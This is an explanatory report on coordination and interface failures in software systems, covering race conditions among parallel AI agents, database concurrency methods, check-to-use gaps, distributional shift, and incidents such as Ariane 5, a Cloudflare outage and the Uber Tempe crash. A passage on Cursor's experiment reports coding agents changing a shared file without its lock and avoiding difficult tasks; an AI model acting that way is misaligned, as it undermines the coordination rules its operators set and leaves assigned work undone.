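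The alarm program had a plain defect, but it was only one cause of the blackout. The official investigators placed most of the blame on FirstEnergy's poor communications, training and tree-trimming. GE's Mike Unum doubted that more testing would have found the error. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, objected that makers of critical systems were ignoring research on building reliable software. Both may be right, because careful design can rule out a race that tests are unlikely to trigger.

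### What "individually safe" leaves out

The Therac-25 and the alarm software contained coding errors, while the design of Amazon's enactor failed only under an unusual delay. The cash-machine program has no fault if only one machine uses the account. But testing any of these programs by itself would have missed the race, because a race needs at least two processes.

An "individually safe" program is therefore safe only while nothing else changes the data it relies on. An engineer who calls a program safe should also state which data it shares, what else can change them, and how long the program can rely on a value after reading it. Amazon's enactor was safe only if no newer plan took effect while it was still applying an older one. Because three enactors worked independently, one slow enactor was enough to violate that condition.

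## What goes wrong when AI agents change the same files and systems?

Amazon's enactor acted on an outdated check, and AI agents can easily make the same mistake. Developers now run several agents at once on the same code, documents or servers, and an agent usually takes much longer than an ordinary program to act on a value it has read.

### Why agents are prone to stale reads

A language model may reason for seconds or minutes before it makes a change, while the tool call that makes the change often takes milliseconds. If the two cash machines took a minute rather than a millisecond between reading and writing the balance, withdrawals at random moments in the same hour would overlap about once in 30 hours instead of once in 1.8 million.

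Agents also read much more than they change. They may search a whole code repository or list every program in a cluster before they start work. If an agent reads 200 files and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing before the agent finishes, the chance that at least one changes is 18%.

Agents can also keep working from old values. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that an agent's context, the text the model works from, only grows. The model treats a value in the context as current until the agent rereads the value or the surrounding software sends an update.

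### A measured example

Lyu and colleagues recorded a failure of this kind on a cluster run by Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines. Each program runs from an *image*, a packaged copy of one version. A bad update had left three services, including one called geo, on the wrong image. Agent A had to find every affected service and restore the right image. Agent B had to prepare a *canary* for geo that used the same image as geo. The canary was a trial copy that would later receive a small share of real traffic.

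| Time | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A lists the services | A finds three with the wrong image |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image | B's context now contains the bad image |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary from that image | A's list does not include the canary |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services | B's record of geo's image is out of date |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had finished before A started, A would have found four faulty services and repaired the canary too. Either order would have left a good canary, so the actual run was not serializable. Nothing raised an alarm, because the canary would stay idle until the next release.

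Lyu and colleagues conclude that neither agent reasoned wrongly and that a stronger model would have done the same. This is fair to B, but less clearly to A. A's final check listed the new canary, but A decided it was outside the incident, even though its task was to find every affected service. A more thorough agent might have caught the fault then. The timing still caused the fault, since the same two agents would have left a good canary if they had worked one after the other.

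### Separate files and separate copies

Developers often try to prevent conflicts by giving each agent different files to change. This prevents a *lost update*, in which two agents read the same version of a file, change different parts of it, and the one that saves last erases the other's work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that got stuck in a similar way. Each agent hit the same bug while trying to compile Linux, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the Linux files with an established compiler, so the agents hit different bugs in different files.

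Agents can act on stale reads even when they write to different files. In the Kubernetes example, A changed only existing services and B only created a new one, so they never wrote to the same object, and the fault came from what they had read. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from programming. One agent reads a file that defines a function called "f_A" and writes a second file that uses it. Meanwhile, another agent renames the function "func_A" in the first file. The second file still uses the old name, so the program no longer works.

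Another approach is to give each agent its own copy of the whole project and merge the copies later. A standard merge compares lines of text, so it would accept both changes in this example. Tests run after the merge would reveal the fault if one of them used the function. But developers usually can't copy and merge a running cluster or a live database.

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) compared these arrangements using Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the paper's system, CAID, a manager agent divides the work among other agents, which each work in a separate copy and run tests before merging. In the shared arrangement, the manager assigned each agent different files and warned the agents not to interfere with each other. The tasks came from PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce the code behind a research paper, and Commit0-Lite, which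 asks them to write a software library.

| Arrangement | PaperBench | Commit0-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.2% | 53.1% |
| Several agents, shared workspace, different files | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| Several agents, separate copies (CAID) | 63.3% | 59.1% |

Separate copies gave the best score on both PaperBench and Commit0-Lite. The shared workspace did worse than a single agent only on PaperBench, where the manager had to work out from the paper which files the project would need. The scores don't show how many of the lost points were due to stale reads or lost updates. CAID cost about twice as much as a single agent on PaperBench and four times as much on Commit0-Lite. It also took longer on both, even though its agents worked in parallel.

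### Locks and restarts

Databases have two standard methods for making concurrent tasks serializable. In *two-phase locking*, a task locks each item before using it and takes no new locks once it has released any. Several tasks can lock the same item for reading, but a task can lock an item for writing only if no other task has locked it. In *optimistic concurrency control*, tasks take no locks and keep their changes in a private buffer. When a task finishes, the database checks whether anything the task read has changed. If nothing has, the changes take effect. Otherwise, the database discards them and the task starts again.

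Both methods suit tasks that last milliseconds. An agent may hold its locks for minutes while others wait, and restarting it wastes minutes of reasoning. Locking can also cause a *deadlock*, in which two tasks each wait for a lock that the other holds. This happens easily with agents, because two agents tend to read widely at the start and then each need to change something the other has read.

Lyu and colleagues tested these methods on ten pairs of tasks, half in simulated office software and half on Kubernetes. The original tasks were independent, so they wrote a conflicting partner for each. They ran every pair ten times under each method and counted a trial as correct if the outcome matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order. The table gives speed and model cost relative to running one agent at a time.

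| Method | Speed | Model cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5 | about 1 | 13% of trials correct |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | Correctness within about 5% of sequential runs |

Far more trials were correct with either database method than with no coordination, but both methods lost nearly all the benefit of working in parallel. The 13% figure does not measure how often uncoordinated agents fail in ordinary work, because every pair was designed to conflict.

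Agents can also misuse locks. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an experiment at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Coding agents claimed tasks through a shared file protected by a lock. Some held the lock too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without it, and twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. In a later post, Cursor adds that more detailed instructions did not help.

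Cursor then let agents read freely but rejected any write based on an outdated read. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks. Finally, Cursor gave the planning to separate agents, and Lin reports that hundreds of workers then ran at once with few conflicts. Carlini's agents also used locks, but each lock covered one task, so an agent that found a task taken could choose another instead of waiting. This may explain part of the difference between the two projects, but neither was a controlled comparison.

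### Notify and repair

CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, uses two abilities of language models that ordinary database programs lack. A model can judge whether a change matters to its plan, and it can redo only the steps that the change affects. The system works as follows:

1. When the agents start, CoAgent fixes an order for them, such as A before B. The final result should match a run in which they worked one after another in that order.
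2. Every tool declares what it reads and changes. Nearly every tool that changes something also comes with a way to undo the change.
3. When an agent reads an item, it sees changes made by agents before it in the order, but not by those after it.
4. Changes take effect immediately. If B has already changed an item when A's change arrives, CoAgent can undo B's change, apply A's and then reapply B's.
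5. If A changes something that B has already read, CoAgent sends B the new value. B decides whether it matters and repairs the affected steps.
6. An action that nobody can undo, such as a payment, waits until all earlier agents have finished.

When Lyu and colleagues ran the Kubernetes example with CoAgent, A's repair of geo took effect after 15.7 seconds. CoAgent notified B, which corrected the canary's image 6.4 seconds later and kept the rest of its work. The run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents ran one at a time, 53.1 with locking and 63.7 with optimistic control. Without coordination, the agents finished in 31.8 seconds but left the bad canary in place.

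Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones, because notices in both directions could create an endless feedback loop. Suppose x and y both start at 8, A must set x to half of y, and B must set y to half of x. If they work at the same time, both write 4. If each then receives notice of the other's change, both write 2, then 1, and so on forever. If A comes first in the order, only B receives a notice. B changes y to 2 and stops, which gives the same result as running A and then B.

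Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent's results are serializable if each agent can succeed alone, every action goes through a tool with a correct declaration, and each agent judges and repairs conflicts correctly. In five of 100 trials, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. The trials used a cheap model, and Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer such errors. But each trial involved only two agents. If an agent misjudged 5% of the notices that mattered, a longer job with 20 such notices would have a 64% chance of at least one mistake.

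It is also hard to ensure that declarations are correct, because an agent that can type any command can read and change things without declaring them. CoAgent therefore uses another agent, which can read the system but not change it, to build tools that declare what they read and change. In a test on 71 Kubernetes tasks, an agent with these tools completed 63, while one that could type any command completed 45. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the guidance the agent gets from the list of tools. The test did not measure whether the declarations were complete.

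### Are coordination failures really timing faults?

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures that researchers blame on poor coordination are concurrency faults, and that developers should treat them that way. Besides stale reads and lost updates, they describe agents that start on a plan before a correction arrives and agents that act on outdated messages. They limit the claim to agents that share changeable state while they reason.

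These examples are convincing. Yang and colleagues also cite Geng and Neubig's PaperBench scores, which give the argument some support, but not the Commit0-Lite scores, in which agents sharing a workspace did better than a single agent. Yang and colleagues' other main statistics depend on treating other researchers' failure categories as concurrency faults.

Two of these categories come from a test in *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *Position*. Each agent received part of the data for a problem, such as finding the largest number in a list. The agents exchanged information, and all of them had to give the right answer. In 37.2% of the runs that Liu and colleagues classified, an agent answered before it had heard from enough others. One answered after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. In 29.9% of runs, the agents gave different answers.

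The original data never changed, so neither problem is a stale read. Yang and colleagues attribute the early answers to a missing *barrier*, a rule that makes agents wait until the others are ready. A barrier could help, but the agents were already free to wait and misjudged how much information they needed. Yang and colleagues attribute the different answers to conflicting states, but agents can also disagree because some of them miscalculated. Liu and colleagues themselves conclude that reasoning was the main weakness, since agents often had the data they needed but failed to combine it correctly.

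Yang and colleagues also add the two percentages and report the total, 67.1%, as a share of failures. But the percentages are of all 301 classified runs, including successful ones, and the total counts 67 runs twice because they had both problems. At least one of the problems occurred in 135 runs, which is 45% of all runs and up to 91% of the 148 that failed. The corrected share of failures could be higher than 67.1%, but it supports the argument only if the two problems are concurrency faults.

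Liu and colleagues also report a 100% loss of performance "at high contention". This figure comes from the hardest tasks, where groups of 50 or 100 agents running GPT-OSS-120B solved nothing, while a single agent with all the data solved 27% and 10%, respectively. But they varied the number of agents and the amount of data, not how often agents competed for the same item.

The match is weakest for MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). Yang and colleagues attribute one of its groups, with 36.9% of failures, to stale reads and inconsistent state. *ToMAS* (2026) describes this group as failures to track or respond to other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to its own data, lists six kinds of failure in the group:

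- restarting a conversation
- not asking for clarification
- drifting from the task
- withholding information
- ignoring another agent's input
- acting against one's own stated reasoning

None of these failures requires a value to change after an agent has read it. The most common in that data, at 13.2%, was an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can happen with only one agent. Some late corrections may count as ignored input, which *LumiMAS* (2025) defines as disregarding other agents' contributions, but ignored input accounted for only 1.9%.

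Yang and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks cannot separate concurrency failures from limits in the models' abilities, and their own percentages do not separate the two either. They propose tests that would, by varying how often agents compete for the same items and counting the resulting conflicts.

### The gap between check and use

A stale read becomes a security problem if someone deliberately changes a value between an agent's check and its next action. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ways to close this gap. They selected 66 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, each of which needed at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that 56 of these relied on a check whose result could change before the agent used it. They then tried three defences, mainly with GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

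- Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks and actions reduced the number of risky plans from 55 to 53.
- An automatic monitor looked for risky pairs of tool calls. It detected 25% of the risky sequences in the collection's model solutions, but only 14% of those the agent planned itself.
- Joining two tool calls into one reduced the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

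With all three defences, the share of completed runs with such a weakness fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks. Joining calls shortened the gap most, because the model no longer reasoned between them. But calls can't be joined when the model needs the first result to decide what to do next. Lilienthal and Hong call the joined calls atomic, meaning indivisible, but even a gap of 0.07 seconds leaves time for a change unless the service carries out both steps as a single operation.

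### Guards that block harmless actions

A *guard* checks an action at the moment it takes effect. The simplest guards reject any action based on outdated information, even though many of those actions are still safe. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with 16 database operations. In one, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and then asks to put it into use. The table shows how three kinds of guard respond if something changes in between.

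| Change after the agent's read | Guard against any change | Guard against changes to the record | Guard that checks the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An auditor adds a note to its record | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A program writes an unrelated log entry | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

In the main tests, 45.5% of actions were unsafe without a guard, and all three guards stopped every unsafe action. In 1,600 trials with harmless changes, the guard against any change blocked every action, the guard against changes to the record blocked 80%, and the guard that checked the conditions blocked none. The researchers chose the mix of changes, so these rates would differ in a real system.

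A guard that checks conditions covers only the ones someone has written down. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside the written conditions, such as a new reference to a file that an agent was about to delete. The condition-checking guard let all five unsafe actions through, while the other two guards stopped the action in three of the five cases. CoAgent leaves the same judgement to a language model, which might detect an unwritten condition but can also misjudge an obvious one.

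Zheng and colleagues then tried to repair the file-deletion guard. Adding a search for references was not enough, because the search missed any reference that another program was still saving, and all 100 test deletions in that situation were unsafe. When both programs had to lock the file's record first, no deletions were unsafe, and a typical deletion took 2.3 milliseconds when no other program interfered. Locks can therefore be practical for agents if the database takes them after the model finishes reasoning and holds them only during the final check and write.

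A guard against changes to the record compares the record's current version number with an expected one, so the source of the expected number matters. When the guard used the number the model had written in its request, 4.9% of actions were unsafe. Some small models often wrote the wrong number, which sometimes happened to match the record's new version. When the guard used the number the surrounding software had stored from the original read, no unsafe action got through in the same tests.

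The information in a refusal affected how often the models tried again. The models repeated the unsafe request in 48.2% of cases when Zheng and colleagues told them only that the version had changed and showed them a possibly outdated copy of the record. Showing the current record instead reduced this to 26.6%. When the refusal included the failed condition and its current value, the rate was 1.6%, and the guard still had to block those requests.

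## How does one module's valid output become another's dangerous input?

An agent that makes a stale read acts on an outdated value. A component can also fail on a current, correct value because nobody designed or tested it for such a value.

### Distributional shift at an interface

Suppose engineers test a component on inputs from a distribution P, which describes how often each input occurs. An upstream change then gives the component inputs from a different distribution, Q. This is distributional shift at an interface. The upstream change may be an improvement, and every new input may meet the sender's specification. The component itself has not changed, so it would still pass its old tests.

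The *total variation distance* between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the share of probability that has to move to turn P into Q. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. If the loss on each input lies between 0 (success) and 1 (complete failure), then

expected loss under Q ≤ expected loss under P + TV(P, Q).

*MMLA* (2026) gives a slightly more general version, in which the loss can have any maximum. The result holds because each input x adds (Q(x) − P(x)) × L(x) to the difference between the two expected losses, where L(x) is the loss on x. The difference is largest if the component fails on every input that has become more common and succeeds on every input that has become rarer. It then equals the total variation distance, which is the probability that has moved.

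Suppose a component failed on 1% of its test inputs, and an upstream change moves 5% of its inputs to values nobody tested. The bound allows a failure rate of up to 6%. Out of 10,000 inputs, the component used to fail on 100. If it fails on all 500 changed inputs and had handled all their original values correctly, it now fails on 600. If it handles all 500 correctly and their original values included the 100 old failures, it now fails on none. More tests on inputs from P would not narrow this range of 0 to 600 failures.

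The same shift can reverse which of two components fails less often. For example, if 5% of inputs are ones that only the first component can handle, and the shift replaces them with ones that only the second can handle, the first's failure rate would rise from 1% to 6% while the second's would fall from 8% to 3%.

### Why the bound is loose

The bound allows for the component failing on every input that has become more common, although it may handle many of them well. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves a similar bound for classifiers, with an extra term for cases where the correct answer to the same input has changed. Even without that term, the paper's bound would allow a failure rate of 11% in the example, because it uses twice the total variation distance.

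They point out that this measure counts differences between the distributions that could not affect the classifier's errors, and that nobody can estimate it accurately from a limited sample without knowing more about the distributions. They therefore propose a narrower measure, which engineers can estimate by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the second classifier can't tell them apart, the measured shift is small. But the resulting bound also depends on how well any single classifier could do on both kinds of input, and engineers can't find that out without correct answers for the new ones.

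Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that when inputs fall outside the tested range, earlier bounds contain a term with no definite value, because the old data cannot show what the correct answer would have been for those inputs. Their own method compares new inputs with nearby old ones, which works even when the ranges differ. However, it assumes that the model's output and the loss change gradually as the input changes. A program with a hard limit violates this assumption because it may work at the limit and crash one step above it.

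### Why it matters which inputs changed

A failure rate also gives every failure the same weight, however serious it is. Suppose a program alerts doctors to dangerous blood results, and a hospital moves 5% of its tests to a new analyser that reports in different units. The bound on the failure rate is 6% whichever tests are moved. If the new analyser handles routine check-ups, few of its results will be dangerous, but if it serves the emergency department, they may include those of most patients who need urgent treatment.

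A *safety case*, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, must therefore identify which inputs changed and what harm would follow if the component failed on them. It must also consider whether failures would occur together, since the old 1% may have been scattered among patients, while the new failures might affect every patient in one department.

### Ariane 5 Flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 39 seconds after the command to start its main engine. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in software that had worked well on the Ariane 4.

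Each rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and movement. A main computer used these measurements to steer the engine nozzles. Before launch, an alignment program in each unit worked out which way the unit was pointing, assuming the rocket was standing still. On Ariane 4 this program kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds without repeating the alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

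The alignment program calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value always stayed below the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 37 seconds after the engine command the value exceeded the limit and the conversion failed. The unit then shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error.

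The main computer could not switch to the backup unit, which ran the same software, measured the same flight, and had failed in the same way one 72-millisecond cycle earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The main computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the air tore its boosters loose, and the rocket destroyed itself as designed.

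Two interfaces failed here. The conversion received a correct value that was too large for it, and the main computer received a genuine diagnostic message instead of a measurement.

Engineers had looked for conversions that might fail and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

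The decision to shut down the processor came from a habit of planning only for random hardware faults, which an identical backup can handle. The board noted that the supplier had followed its specification, and attributed the loss to errors in both the specification and the design.

Tests could have revealed the problem. The supplier tested the units thoroughly for environmental conditions, but not with Ariane 5's trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight used software models instead of the real units, partly because engineers already considered the units fully qualified. After the loss, investigators ran the real software with the flight's trajectory and reproduced the failure.

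Ariane 4's successful flights gave no reason to think this value would be safe on Ariane 5. Any Ariane 5 on a similar trajectory would have exceeded the limit, so if each flight counts as one input, the total variation distance between the two rockets' input distributions was close to 1. At that distance, the bound allows almost any failure rate, however many Ariane 4 flights had succeeded.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

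Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects traffic for other companies' websites. On 18 November 2025, many visitors to those sites got error pages for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

One of Cloudflare's products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model bases its score on traits of the request, called *features*. Cloudflare generated a file of these features every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network, so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

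At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the permissions on the database that supplied the file. They wanted each query to run under the account of the user who made it, so that one bad query would affect fewer people. The query that built the feature file asked for the columns of a table but did not specify which database the table was in. Until then, it had access to only one. After the change, it also returned columns from the underlying tables in a second database, so the list contained duplicates. The permissions worked as intended and the results were accurate, but the query's author had relied on the old restriction.

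The program that loaded the file reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use, but the new file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare says the number of rows more than doubled, but doubling 60 gives only 120, and it does not explain the rest of the increase. The newer version of its traffic software could not handle the resulting error, so it crashed and returned error pages.

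The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have blocked many real visitors too. As on Ariane 5, a downstream component treated the result of a failure as ordinary data, which can be harder to notice than a crash.

The pattern of errors also misled the engineers. They were introducing the new permissions gradually, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database ran the query, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page went down at the same time for an unrelated reason, and the team at first suspected an attack. They had an older file in place by 14:30, and all services were back to normal by 17:06.

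The fault was in the way the surrounding software built and loaded the model's list of features, so a more accurate model would not have prevented the outage. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies two interfaces where the company could have contained the error. The loader could have used a validated default file, and the traffic software could have let requests through when the bot detector failed. Either change would have let some bots in, but for most websites that is better than going offline.

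A second outage, on 5 December 2025, affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare later concluded that both outages came from code that assumed its inputs would always be valid. Its programmers must now ensure that every service checks whether the systems it depends on are in an expected state. The company believes its new rules would have stopped both faults before release. This is plausible for the crash, since an automatic review can easily find code that ignores an error. The query would have been harder to catch, because a reviewer would have had to realise that it relied on a permission setting elsewhere.

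### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the system's calculations almost second by second.

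One part of the system labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Another part used the label and the object's earlier positions to predict where the object would go. If the label changed, the system ignored the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It assumed that anything labelled "other" was standing still.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
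|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Changes several times between vehicle and other | Changes between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
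| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The path predictor could handle every one of these labels, but it depended on a label staying the same long enough to build up a history. Each change of label erased the evidence that the woman was walking steadily across the road.

The case is less clear-cut than Ariane 5, because the labels themselves were wrong. The system never identified her as a pedestrian. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. To predict that she would cross, it would have needed to label her continuously as a pedestrian and track her movement. Her earlier positions would have given it evidence of that movement whatever the label.

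Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised system braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. But the revised system also labelled the pedestrian correctly, so the simulation does not show how much the retained history contributed.

### The delay before braking

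The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph (70 km/h). Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second in such cases, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system did not alert the operator when this second began.

When the second was over, the system could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

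The delay only partly explains the death. Uber limited both how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, so the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. By a rough calculation, even if the system had started to brake within these limits as soon as it recognised the emergency, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The failure to predict her path had already used up most of the time available.

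The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Uber thus avoided one possible interaction failure by removing a layer of protection.

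Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed for which the feature was designed. But closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found that the same model could avoid a dummy pushing a bicycle or slow significantly before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed priority rules with Volvo so the two systems could operate together.

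### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, not any of these technical faults. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and avoid hitting her.

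Uber's failings made this more likely. People are poor at supervising automation that rarely fails, and the NTSB concluded that Uber had not planned adequately for that weakness. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras facing the operators, and it had no safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB also listed the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing, as contributing factors.

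The interface faults were separate from the operator's conduct. The path predictor would have lost the woman's tracking history even if the operator had been paying attention, though an attentive operator might have prevented the crash. Uber relied on the operator as part of the safety system, and the car's design assumed that a person would notice a hazard without an alert and respond within about a second. Better supervision would have made that response more likely, and keeping the tracking history would have made the car less dependent on it.

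### Assumptions and checks

The table compares the main assumption in each case with what people knew and with a check that could have exposed the problem.

| Case | Assumption | Who knew | Check at the interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Horizontal bias fits into 16 bits | Several project partners knew that the conversion was unprotected, but the reason was hard to find in the documents | Run the real unit with Ariane 5's trajectory, or compare the expected values with the limit |
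| Cloudflare | The query finds each column once | Cloudflare does not identify anyone who knew that the query relied on the permissions | Count the features and look for duplicates before sending the file out |
| Tempe | Labels stay the same long enough to predict a path | The NTSB does not report whether anyone at Uber foresaw the effect of changing labels | Test the predictor on moving objects whose labels keep changing |

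In each case, part of the relevant knowledge was available, but nobody had compared one component's guarantee with the next one's assumption. The Ariane 5 project could have compared its trajectory data with the unit's limit. Cloudflare's loader had an explicit limit of 200 features, but nothing prevented a larger file from reaching it. Uber trained its operators to expect pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, but its software did not allow for this.

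A check at the interface helps only if it runs early enough and triggers a safe response. Ariane 5, Cloudflare and Uber all had software that detected the problem but responded in a way that suited a different one. Ariane 5's software detected the failed conversion and shut down the processor, which is reasonable after a hardware fault. Cloudflare's loader detected that the file was too large and crashed, which is tolerable if the error is practically impossible. Uber's system eventually detected the emergency but then waited a second, which is sensible if most alarms are false.

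The Tempe check is also harder to design. For Ariane 5 and Cloudflare, engineers could compare one number with a fixed limit. Every label in Tempe was in the permitted set, so a check would have had to compare several consecutive labels with the object's movement. Engineers would also have had to decide how many changes were too many, since an automated car sometimes changes a label to correct a mistake.

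## What changes between the stages of a chain of language models?

The stages of a language-model pipeline usually pass each other ordinary text. Engineers can't check that text against a fixed limit, as they could the numbers in the Ariane 5 and Cloudflare cases. A stage can follow its instructions exactly and write an accurate message that still leaves out something the next stage needs.

### When a better model makes the next one worse

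Researchers studied a version of this problem before language-model pipelines became common. Sculley and colleagues had warned that improving one model can harm the models that depend on it until engineers retrain them. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that retraining does not always help. The paper defines a *self-defeating improvement* as an update that makes one model more accurate but leaves a later model less accurate, even after engineers retrain the later model on the new outputs.

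One cause is *approximation error*, which occurs when the later model is too simple to use the better information. Suppose one model estimates patients' temperatures, and a second learns a single cutoff above which it calls a doctor. Patients need a doctor if they are below 35°C or above 38°C. The old estimator reports very cold patients as very hot, so a cutoff of 38°C happens to catch everyone who needs help. An improved estimator reports cold patients correctly, and the second model now misses them. Retraining it can't fix this, because no single cutoff separates the patients who need a doctor from those who don't.

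Wu and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a diagram of red and green points. The upstream model predicts where each point lies, and the downstream model separates the colours with a straight line. The improved upstream model puts the points closer to their true positions, but the true boundary between the colours is more curved, so even the best straight line misclassifies more points.

Another cause is *estimation error*, which occurs when the downstream model could use the better information but has too few examples to learn how. In a second diagram, the downstream model can draw curved boundaries but has only six labelled points. After the upstream model improves, the best boundary is more complicated, and six points are not enough to find it. More data would fix this, whereas approximation error requires a more flexible model.

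An upstream model can also improve at something the downstream model does not need. An image model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may do so by representing all dogs alike, which harms a later model that has to tell breeds apart. Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of camera images.

Developers of language-model pipelines rarely retrain one stage when another changes. They usually write an instruction for each stage, and that instruction determines what information the stage passes to the next.

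### The decomposition tax

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much accuracy a pipeline loses because its later stages don't receive the original problem. Their main pipeline solves a mathematics problem in four stages. The first lists the quantities and the question, and the later ones turn this list into arithmetic and an answer. The researchers compared the pipeline's accuracy when each stage received only the previous stage's output with its accuracy when each stage also received the original problem. The *decomposition tax* is the difference between these two accuracies. The model, stages, instructions and output length limit were the same in both cases.

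The study covered 21 open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, so it does not show how much larger models behave. Each model solved 200 problems from each of two collections, MATH-500 and GSM-Hard. The largest tax in the main tests was that of gemma-3-12B on MATH-500:

| Arrangement | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Four stages, each sees only the previous output | 15.0% |
| Four stages, each also sees the original problem | 55.5% |
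| One call to the same model | 79.5% |

The tax here is 40.5 percentage points. Of the 20 models that ran the main pipeline under the same conditions, 17 had a tax clearly above zero on MATH-500 and 16 did on GSM-Hard. Showing the problem to every stage typically recovered about 63% of the gap between the pipeline and a single call. Even with this change, the pipeline beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons, so it would usually have been better not to divide the work.

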